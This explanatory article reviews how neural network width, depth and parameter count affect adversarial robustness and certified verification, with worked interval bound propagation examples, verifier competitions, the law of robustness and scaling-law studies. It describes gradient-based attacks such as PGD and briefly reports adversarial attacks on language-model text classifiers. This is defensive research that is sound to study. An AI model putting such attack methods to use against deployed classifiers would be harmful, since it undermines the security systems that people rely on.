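# Network size and certified robustness: whether small neural networks are less robust to bounded perturbations, and how width and depth affect verification

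## What does it mean to certify a classifier, and what makes a network small?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Certifying a classifier at an input means proving that no change to that input, up to a stated size, alters the assigned class. Researchers turned to such proofs because tiny, deliberately chosen changes can make an otherwise accurate neural network misclassify an image, and because many early defences failed once attackers adapted to them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example outside image classification, a malware detector that should not start classifying a malicious file as safe after a minor edit to the file's binary code.

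Some networks are far easier to certify than others, partly because of their size. A small network is easier to analyse, but it may lack the capacity to learn a robust rule, which would leave little robustness to certify. Whether small networks have fewer guarantees than large ones depends on the balance between these effects, and on how a study measures robustness and defines "small".

### ReLU networks and perturbations

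Most of this research uses ReLU networks, which alternate affine layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). An affine layer maps a vector z to Wz + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is the bias vector. The ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces every negative entry with zero. The final affine layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

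Each entry that passes through a ReLU is a neuron, or hidden unit. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The parameter count is the total number of weights and biases. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Doubling the width of a fully connected network therefore doubles its neurons but roughly quadruples its weights, while doubling the depth roughly doubles both. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each set produces one channel, and the layer's width usually means its number of channels.

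A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change to the input. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the two that matter most here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. All inputs within distance ε of a given input form a ball around it, and ε is called the perturbation radius. For an input with two entries, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. For images, ε is usually written as a fraction of 255 because colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 2.

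The margin between the correct class and a rival is the correct class's logit minus the rival's. Robustness at an input depends on the minimum of this margin over the ball. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, no perturbation within ε can change the predicted class. The certified radius of an input is the largest ε at which a given method can prove this.

### Three accuracies

True robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that no perturbation within ε can turn into an error. For all but small networks nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers report two substitutes that lie on either side of it:

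certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack has searched the ball for an error. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Such a search can miss errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which PGD found no error in 200 steps with 10 random restarts, although an exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

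Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that some method has proved robust at radius ε. As Li and colleagues point out, a proof can fail because the input is not robust or because the method is too loose to show that it is. We therefore can't tell from a low certified accuracy alone whether the network is fragile or the method is too loose.

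Terminology varies between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Elsewhere, "empirical" usually refers to accuracy measured under attack, which is an upper bound.

The gap between the two bounds can be very large. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one convolutional architecture with several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD training uses the perturbed images that the attack finds. IBP training minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, and MTL-IBP mixes the two losses. The figures below are for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

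| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The IBP network's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, because it must lie between 55.99% and 56.10%. The PGD network's could be nearly anything up to 72.41%. The "about 0%" is a rough figure based on the first ten test images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and proved none of them robust. Li and colleagues report that exact methods have proved high robustness for small networks with strong training of this kind, so the figure probably reflects a weak proof more than a fragile network.

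All three networks are the same size, so width and depth don't explain the 64-point spread in certified accuracy. A comparison of small and large networks that also varies the training method may mostly measure the effect of training.

Robustness, verifiability and the computation needed for a proof are separate quantities. Robustness is a property of the network alone. Verifiability is how much of that robustness a verifier can prove within given limits on time and hardware, so it also depends on the verifier. Two networks with equal certified accuracy may still require very different amounts of computation to verify.

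### Verifiers and time limits

A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or establishes that an error exists, for every query. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the query into cases and bounds each one. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input is robust; if not, the result may be "unknown". Incomplete verifiers need much less computation, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks interval bound propagation as needing the least of all.

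A complete verifier can need a lot of time, because the exact problem is NP-complete. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define a single query as a property, a network and a timeout. The timeouts in one benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per query for a set of 100. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong result loses 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, so a complete verifier that runs out of time scores no better on that query than an incomplete one that returns "unknown".

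Timeouts also affect published scores. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver 10 minutes per image, then tried a looser method, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. This is the cautious choice, and it made little difference for their smallest network. In one case, 58 of 10,000 test images timed out, so certified accuracy was at most 0.58 percentage points too low. The same rule lowers the score more for a network whose queries time out more often, which can make a large network look less robust than it is.

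The choice of verifier can affect certified accuracy as much as the time limit does. For the same CIFAR-10 network at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 44.12% of test images with interval bounds alone and 50.02% with the exact solver and its fallback.

The first inequality also has a caveat, because it assumes that the verifier's proofs are sound. Li and colleagues report that some complete verifiers are unsound, because floating-point rounding errors can lead them to accept a network that misclassifies a point in the ball. This risk makes the competition's heavy penalty for wrong results easier to understand.

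Two other methods give a guarantee without this kind of search. A 1-Lipschitz network is built so that its output never changes by more than its input does. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. It costs about as much as running the network twice. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write each interval as a centre c and a radius δ, which makes the procedure short:

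1. At the input, c is the input itself and δ is ε for every entry.
2. An affine layer turns the centre into Wc + b and the radius into |W|δ, where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value.
3. At a ReLU, compute the two ends of each interval, c − δ and c + δ, and apply ReLU to both. The midpoint and half-width of the result are the new centre and radius.
4. Repeat up to the margin. If the lower end is above zero for every rival class, the proof is complete.

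Step 2 uses absolute values because each entry can raise or lower the sum by up to its radius times the size of its weight, and the bound assumes the worst case, where all entries shift the sum in the same direction. The bound is exact for a single layer but can be far too loose over several, as a network with a single input shows.

Let x lie in [−1, 1], so the centre is 0 and the radius 1. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 1), and the margin is the first minus the second minus 0.5. On this interval neither x + 2 nor x + 1 is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin is

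(x + 2) − (x + 1) − 0.5 = 0.5

for every x. The network is robust on the whole interval.

IBP gives the hidden units centres 2 and 1, each with radius 1, so their intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2]. ReLU leaves both unchanged. The margin then has centre 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, which gives the interval [−1.5, 2.5]. Because the lower end is negative, IBP cannot certify the network, even though it is robust. The margin could equal −1.5 only if the first unit were 1, which requires x = −1, and the second were 2, which requires x = 1. No single input does both, but IBP includes this case because it bounds each unit separately and ignores that they share an input.

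IBP can prove robustness at a smaller radius. Around x = 0, its interval for the margin is 0.5 ± 2ε for any ε up to 1, so the proof succeeds only for ε below 0.25. The true margin stays positive until x falls to −1.5, so the network is robust out to a distance of 1.5, six times as far as IBP can certify. IBP can also prove the original claim with more computation, by splitting [−1, 1] into five equal pieces and bounding each separately, because the margin on every piece is then between 0.1 and 0.9.

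Mao and colleagues attribute the loss to the order of two operations. To find the exact range of a purely linear network, one multiplies the weight matrices and then takes absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. In the example, the exact calculation gives |1 − 1| = 0 and IBP gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the tightness of the bounds (the exact width divided by the IBP width) is zero. IBP is also too loose in their own illustration, a small network with two inputs. The rival class's score minus the correct class's score never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP's upper bound on that difference is 0.6, which is too high to certify it.

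### Guarantees in different norms

All the scores quoted so far use the ℓ∞ norm. Work on 1-Lipschitz networks often uses ℓ2 instead, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider only ℓ2 in *LipNeXt*. Scores under the two norms look alike in a table, so readers can easily compare them by mistake.

If each of d entries changes by at most a, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most a√d, with equality when every entry changes by the full amount. An ℓ2 guarantee of radius r therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes up to r/√d, but not all larger ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, common in that line of work, covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 0.65/255, less than one brightness level.

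Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, convert in the other direction, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 guarantee must reach 0.4347 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 1.739 to cover 8/255. The common ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.141, a third of the first figure and a twelfth of the second. The gap widens with the size of the input. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, apply the same factor of 1/√d to convert ℓ2 radii from randomized smoothing into ℓ∞ radii.

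However, the ℓ2 guarantee covers some changes that an ℓ∞ guarantee at 2/255 does not, such as moving a single colour value by 36 levels while all the others stay fixed. Neither guarantee implies the other, so if a large network scores 70% at ℓ2 radius 36/255 and a small one scores 60% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, we cannot conclude anything about the effect of size.

### What counts as small

"Small" may mean few parameters, few neurons, few layers or few nonzero weights, and studies differ in which of these they vary. The measures can even rank the same networks in different orders. Gowal and colleagues used four networks:

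| Network | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8,300 | 471,000 |
| Medium | 47,000 | 1.2 million |
| Large | 230,000 | 17 million |
| WideResNet-10-10 | 1.8 million | 8 million |

The WideResNet has less than half as many parameters as the "large" network but nearly eight times as many neurons. Convolution explains much of the difference, because it uses the same weights at every position in the image. A bigger image therefore means more neurons but no more convolutional weights, and the WideResNet worked on 64 × 64 images, while the others worked on images of 32 × 32 or smaller.

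The steps between the first three networks are also uneven. The medium network has six hidden layers where the small one has three, and its layers have more channels, so a difference in their results could come from depth or width. The medium and large networks both have six hidden layers and differ mainly in the number of channels. The labels also vary between papers, and an earlier group called this "medium" network "large".

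A network can also be small in its number of nonzero weights. Pruning, which sets less important weights to zero, can remove most of the weights while leaving every layer and neuron in place. The pruned network takes up little storage, but a verifier that splits neurons into cases may have as many neurons to split as before.

The number of parameters varies most of all. The networks in the 2025 competition run from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and the malware classifiers among them have between 102,000 and 1.5 million. Hu and colleagues, whose own networks have one to two billion parameters, describe earlier 1-Lipschitz networks of up to 32 million as small, although 32 million is more than twenty times the size of the largest malware classifier in the competition.

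## Do small networks lack the capacity to be robust?

A verifier cannot prove more robustness than a network has, so better proof methods will not help small networks if they are too simple to learn robust rules. Very small networks are too simple, at least at large perturbation radii. Beyond a modest size, extra width adds much less robustness, and the training method matters at least as much as size. Most of the evidence comes from measuring accuracy under attack, which can overstate true robust accuracy.

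### Very small networks under adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on perturbed images found by PGD, rather than on the original images. Most later work on robustness to attack builds on this method, called adversarial training.

The argument that robustness requires more capacity is geometric. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points in the plane. Draw a square ℓ∞ ball around each point. The line may cut through some of the squares, in which case a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. A network needs more capacity to represent those bends.

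They tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The smallest network had a convolutional layer with two filters, another with four, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, for roughly 13,000 parameters in all. They built larger networks by repeatedly doubling the number of filters and units. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This radius is very large, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

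Even the low-capacity networks could learn to classify accurately when trained on ordinary images, but when trained against PGD attacks, they assigned every image to the same class. Perturbing an image doesn't change a constant answer, so a verifier could certify it immediately, but the answer is right for only about one digit in ten.

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read approximate figures off the published plot. Accuracy under attack jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, or four times the starting width. A further fifteenfold increase in size, to 3 million parameters, raises accuracy only to about 95%.

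On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version about ten times as wide. The wider network reached 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255. The loss on perturbed images fell as capacity grew.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes the benefit of capacity. Widening its seven-layer network helped against attacks transferred from other networks, but not against the optimisation-based Carlini–Wagner attack. This objection doesn't seem to apply to PGD training. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under a PGD attack that used the Carlini–Wagner loss, about the same as under ordinary PGD.

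### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke offer a theoretical reason why robustness might require a large network. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If a two-class network outputs +1 at some point and its Lipschitz constant is L, the output cannot fall to zero within an ℓ2 distance of 1/L. A smaller L therefore guarantees a larger radius within which the predicted class stays the same.

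Take n training points in d dimensions and a family of networks with p parameters. With high probability, every network in the family that fits the training data to a mean squared error at least γ below the noise level σ² satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ c · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where c stands for a constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n points at all takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd, which is d times as many.

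The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread uniformly over a sphere have this property. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
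- The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible rule leaves an average squared error of σ² > 0.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the set of inputs where the function is near +1 and the set where it is near −1 cannot both be large, and the smaller set has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Because both labels are common, the chance that the function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ meaningfully, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to give the law.

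MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. But images of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so the relevant dimension may be much lower than 784. The table gives √(nd/p) for the full dimension and for an effective dimension of 15, leaving out the other factors in the bound.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 784 | √(nd/p) with d = 15 |
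|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.14 |

Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which would mean a network needs about 1 to 10 million parameters to be robust. Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The two ranges overlap, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. Their law concerns training error and the ℓ2 norm, while Mądry and colleagues measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

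The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a set of 14 million larger photographs. At the time, the largest robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. The figure depends heavily on the assumed dimension, which is in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for the dimension, which makes nd only 560 million, and robustly trained networks had already reached that size.

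The constants matter too. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, which alone reduces the 28 in the first row to about 0.05. The law is therefore a guide to how the required size grows with the data, but engineers cannot use it to calculate how many parameters a particular task needs.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the growth rate is essentially the best possible, because a sum of n small bumps, one centred on each training point, fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters and a bounded Lipschitz constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs that do not satisfy isoperimetry, though it still assumes noisy labels. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer ReLU networks,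 but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes along which the function bends, so adding duplicate neurons does not loosen it. The limit on weight size is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed one with enormous weights that violates the law.

### Why the law does not make large networks robust

The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that falls as p grows, so a large network can have a small constant but need not. Networks of the same size can also differ greatly in robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 32 and 64 filters on ordinary images, it classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. When they trained the same architecture, with the same number of parameters, against PGD, it classified 89.3% correctly under the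 strongest attack they tried.

The law also implies little about how a small network behaves at a typical input, because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole input space and a single steep region can make it large. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the maximum with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Dividing every logit by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller but changes neither the predictions nor the class stability. They prove that a classifier with about n parameters that fits noisy data must have low stability, and that high stability again takes on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10,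 stability rose with width. These results make a stronger case against small networks than the original law does, because they apply to average inputs.

Both results still concern networks that fit the noise in their training labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that one could avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

Without noise, a small network may be enough if the radius is also small. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to label any N well-separated points correctly and keep each label constant on a ball around its point. When the balls are small compared with the distance between differently labelled points, the network needs about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for ordinary memorisation. Larger balls require more parameters. This is consistent with the MNIST experiment, where the smallest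 networks failed at an unusually large radius. However, the result concerns whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### Width can raise accuracy and lower stability

True robust accuracy requires a prediction to be both correct and stable. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures the two separately. It defines perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class does not change under attack, whether or not that class is correct.

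The networks in the table below are 34-layer WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty for changes in the prediction within the perturbation ball. The widen factor multiplies the number of channels. The first three rows use λ = 6, the value in the original TRADES paper, and the last three use the λ that gave each width its best accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

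| Widen factor | λ | Accuracy without attack | Stability | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network does slightly worse under attack than the middle one. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation. But the narrowest network is by far the worst under attack in both halves of the table, so the result is no reason to prefer a small network.

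Much of the thin network's extra stability also does nothing for accuracy, because it comes from images that the network misclassifies consistently. The share of such images, which is stability minus accuracy under attack, is 21.5% for the thinnest network and 13.1% for the widest at λ = 6. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without attack, the widest network still gets a slightly larger share right under attack (63.8%, against 62.7% for the thinnest).

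Their remedy is to raise λ for wider networks. At the best settings, all three widths are about 72% stable, and the wider networks do better because they are more accurate. The choice of λ matters even more with the original form of adversarial training. With the standard weight of 1, going from widen factor 1 to 10 raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 points, from 47.99% to 50.12%. With the best weight for each width, the gain was 6.5 points. A study that tunes its settings on a small network and reuses them on a large one will therefore underestimate the benefit of size.

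Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues developed Width Adjusted Regularization. It records the ratio of ordinary loss to robustness penalty in a well-tuned thin network, then adjusts λ while the wide network trains to keep the ratio close to that value. For widen factor 10, it reached 56.46% accuracy under attack, about the same as a manual search, in 50 GPU hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, it raised the accuracy of a network of this size from 53.08% to 54.73%.

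### Initialization and depth

To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient of the loss that grows with the square root of width times depth. This bound doesn't prove that wider networks have steeper gradients, but they did measure larger local Lipschitz constants in wider networks during training.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found a less simple relationship. They measured how much a small random perturbation changes the output on average, so a higher value means a less robust network. Their main theorem covers lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. For fully connected ReLU networks with the common He initialization, the average change per unit of radius is at most of order

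√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

where m is the width, L the depth, d the input dimension and o the number of outputs. As width grows, the first term rises until m is about L³/2 and then shrinks towards zero, which leaves a constant. This puts the worst width at around 32 for a 4-layer network and 500 for a 10-layer one, though only roughly, because the theorem omits constant factors. Widening a narrow network can therefore make it less robust at first and more robust later.

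Greater depth raises the bound under He initialization. LeCun initialization, which draws the starting weights with half the variance, adds a factor that halves the bound for every two extra layers. But the signal also weakens at every layer, which makes deep networks initialized this way hard to train.

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. At every depth, sensitivity first rose and then fell as width increased. Greater depth increased sensitivity under He initialization and reduced it under LeCun initialization. For networks whose weights move far from their starting values, their theory covers only the early training of two-layer networks, where greater width always improves robustness. That theorem assumes a width far above n², where n is the number of training examples. For MNIST, n² is 3.6 billion.

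These results concern the average effect of small random perturbations, while Mądry and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, so the findings do not conflict. For a network with one output, the average effect depends on the length of the gradient at the original input. An attacker can follow the gradient as it changes across the ball of allowed perturbations and find a much worse point. Zhu and colleagues also used ordinary training, so their findings may not apply after adversarial training.

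*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also found that deeper networks were more vulnerable, in this case at detecting network intrusions. The average success rate of three gradient-based attacks rose steadily as the classifiers grew from one hidden layer to five, and deeper networks were more vulnerable at every perturbation size tested. The paper suggests that deeper networks have more convoluted decision boundaries. These results are more relevant to a security classifier than results on photographs, but they do not show how the same networks would compare after adversarial training.

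### Compact networks

Most of the networks above are far too large to run comfortably on a phone or sensor. Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab (2023), in *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks*, started from MobileNet-tiny, which has 0.4 million parameters. Each of its blocks increases the number of channels, convolves each channel separately, then reduces the number again. They widened either the middle or the output of the blocks, trained each version with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and attacked it using 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

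| Version | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 million | 69.23% | 39.91% |
| Middle 1.7 times as wide | 0.52 million | 75.98% | 46.81% |
| Middle 4.8 times as wide | 1.09 million | 78.72% | 47.83% |
| Output 1.9 times as wide | 1.09 million | 78.24% | 48.00% |
| Output 2.9 times as wide | 2.28 million | 79.15% | 47.11% |

The first 30% increase in parameters raised accuracy under attack by almost seven points. Doubling the size after that added about one more point, and the largest version lost most of that point. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that width stops helping beyond a threshold. But they kept the other settings fixed, so the small decline may have occurred because the robustness penalty was too weak for the wider network, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

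Robustness depends on how capacity is distributed across a network as well as on the total. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes training compact robust networks by exposing their capacity gradually, cites earlier experiments in which adding parameters did not always improve robustness and shrinking the network's last stage sometimes did.

Another approach is distillation, which trains a large robust network and then teaches a small one to imitate it. *ProARD* (2025) uses distillation because adversarial training works less well in lightweight networks, and it trains a range of small networks for different devices. Bubeck and Sellke prove that distillation cannot improve on the bound in their law by more than a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. Distillation can still help a small network that has not reached the limits of its capacity. Pruning a large network is another option,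 and it also changes how much computation verification takes.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues report that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in the six years after Mądry and colleagues' work. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the resources used in training, and found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

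Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out a larger study. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. For data of a fixed quality, they modelled the loss under attack as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. More parameters reduce only the first term and more data only the second. E is the part that neither can remove, and it is lower for more realistic synthetic images.

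With good synthetic data, the best use of a larger compute budget is to increase network size and the amount of training data at about the same rate. By this standard, earlier networks were too large and trained on too little data. The previous best network had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. The fitted law predicts that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

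This is good news for moderately small networks, but the study provides no evidence that the formula holds for networks as small as the malware classifiers in the 2025 verification competition. The smallest network in the study had 6 million parameters, four times as many as the largest of those classifiers.

Bartoldson and colleagues used more compute and reached 73.71%, the best result on this benchmark at the time. Their law predicts a plateau near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach, close to a billion times what their best network used.

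Invalid test images explain only part of the ceiling. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming that people would recognise all the others, average human accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%. The sample of judges is tiny and not independent, but a gap of about 17 points remains between the network and people.

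Larger pretrained vision networks also do better in broader tests. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. It is nearly 50% for a ResNet50 and under 15% for the largest network. The "attacks" in this average include random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so the trend does not measure worst-case robustness within a ball.

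*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger language models used as text classifiers need fewer adversarial examples to become resistant, but each round of training takes more compute. The choice of training attack mattered at every size. After training against a weak attack that inserts random tokens, no model reached the target of at most 10% attack success under a stronger search. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that, for images at large perturbation radii, training on one-step attacks gave no protection against PGD.

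Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove that a "safe radius" grows at least as fast as the square root of capacity in a model of in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The proof covers a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks and measures capacity by the dimension of each attention head. The radius measures a shift in the distribution of tasks, so it cannot be compared with a bound on changes to one input. In the paper's tests on 21 real language models, larger models generally tolerated more flipped labels in the examples, although one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than its 7-billion-parameter relative.

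## With interval-based training, does it help to add width or depth?

Adversarial training can make a network robust without making its robustness provable. Certified training is designed to produce provable robustness, and most of it relies on interval bound propagation (IBP). With IBP-based training, extra width usually raises certified accuracy, by a lot in very small networks but by about a percentage point or less in the large ones most studies use. Extra depth seems to help only up to about seven layers.

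Mao and colleagues give the main explanation in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They work out how IBP's error grows with width and depth, and how training must change a network to reduce that error. They have since formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### Tightness

Tightness, written τ, is the exact width of the output range divided by the IBP width. Mao and colleagues analyse it in deep linear networks, which keep the layers of an ordinary network but leave out the ReLUs. If ε is the list of input radii, the radii of the outputs are

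exact: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

Only the exact calculation lets positive and negative terms cancel.

Suppose one input reaches one output through three hidden neurons, and the products of the weights along the three paths are 2, −1 and 0.5. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1.5. IBP adds the absolute values and gets 3.5, so τ is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. If all three products had the same sign, nothing would cancel and τ would be 1.

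IBP is exact for a whole network only if the path products agree in sign for every pair of input and output. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, but they perform poorly. Other networks can meet it too, but the condition is very restrictive. If IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network with no zero weights, the four coefficients linking any two inputs to any two outputs must have a positive product. Such a network cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because the coefficients are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their product is negative. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² coefficients can have freely chosen signs, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

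Zero weights can avoid this restriction. If the hidden layer has one neuron for each input and copies that input, each input reaches each output by a single path, so the next layer's weights can have any sign. But this takes at least as many hidden neurons as inputs.

The exact range of a ReLU network takes too much computation to find, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for an infinitesimal radius. Every neuron is then either on or off around a given input, and deleting the neurons that are off leaves a linear network. This local measure is a good approximation at realistic radii. In a small MNIST network, it was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05 and off by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

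### Looseness before training

IBP is very loose on a network with random initial weights. In a two-layer linear network with hidden width w, each input reaches each output through w paths, and the path products have random signs. Their sum behaves like a random walk of w steps, so its typical size grows as √w. IBP adds up the lengths of all the steps as if they went in the same direction, so its total grows as w. For independent Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected radii is

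τ(w) = √π · Γ((w + 1)/2) / (w · Γ(w/2)) ≈ √(π/2w),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At width 500, τ is about 0.056, so the IBP range is about 18 times too wide.

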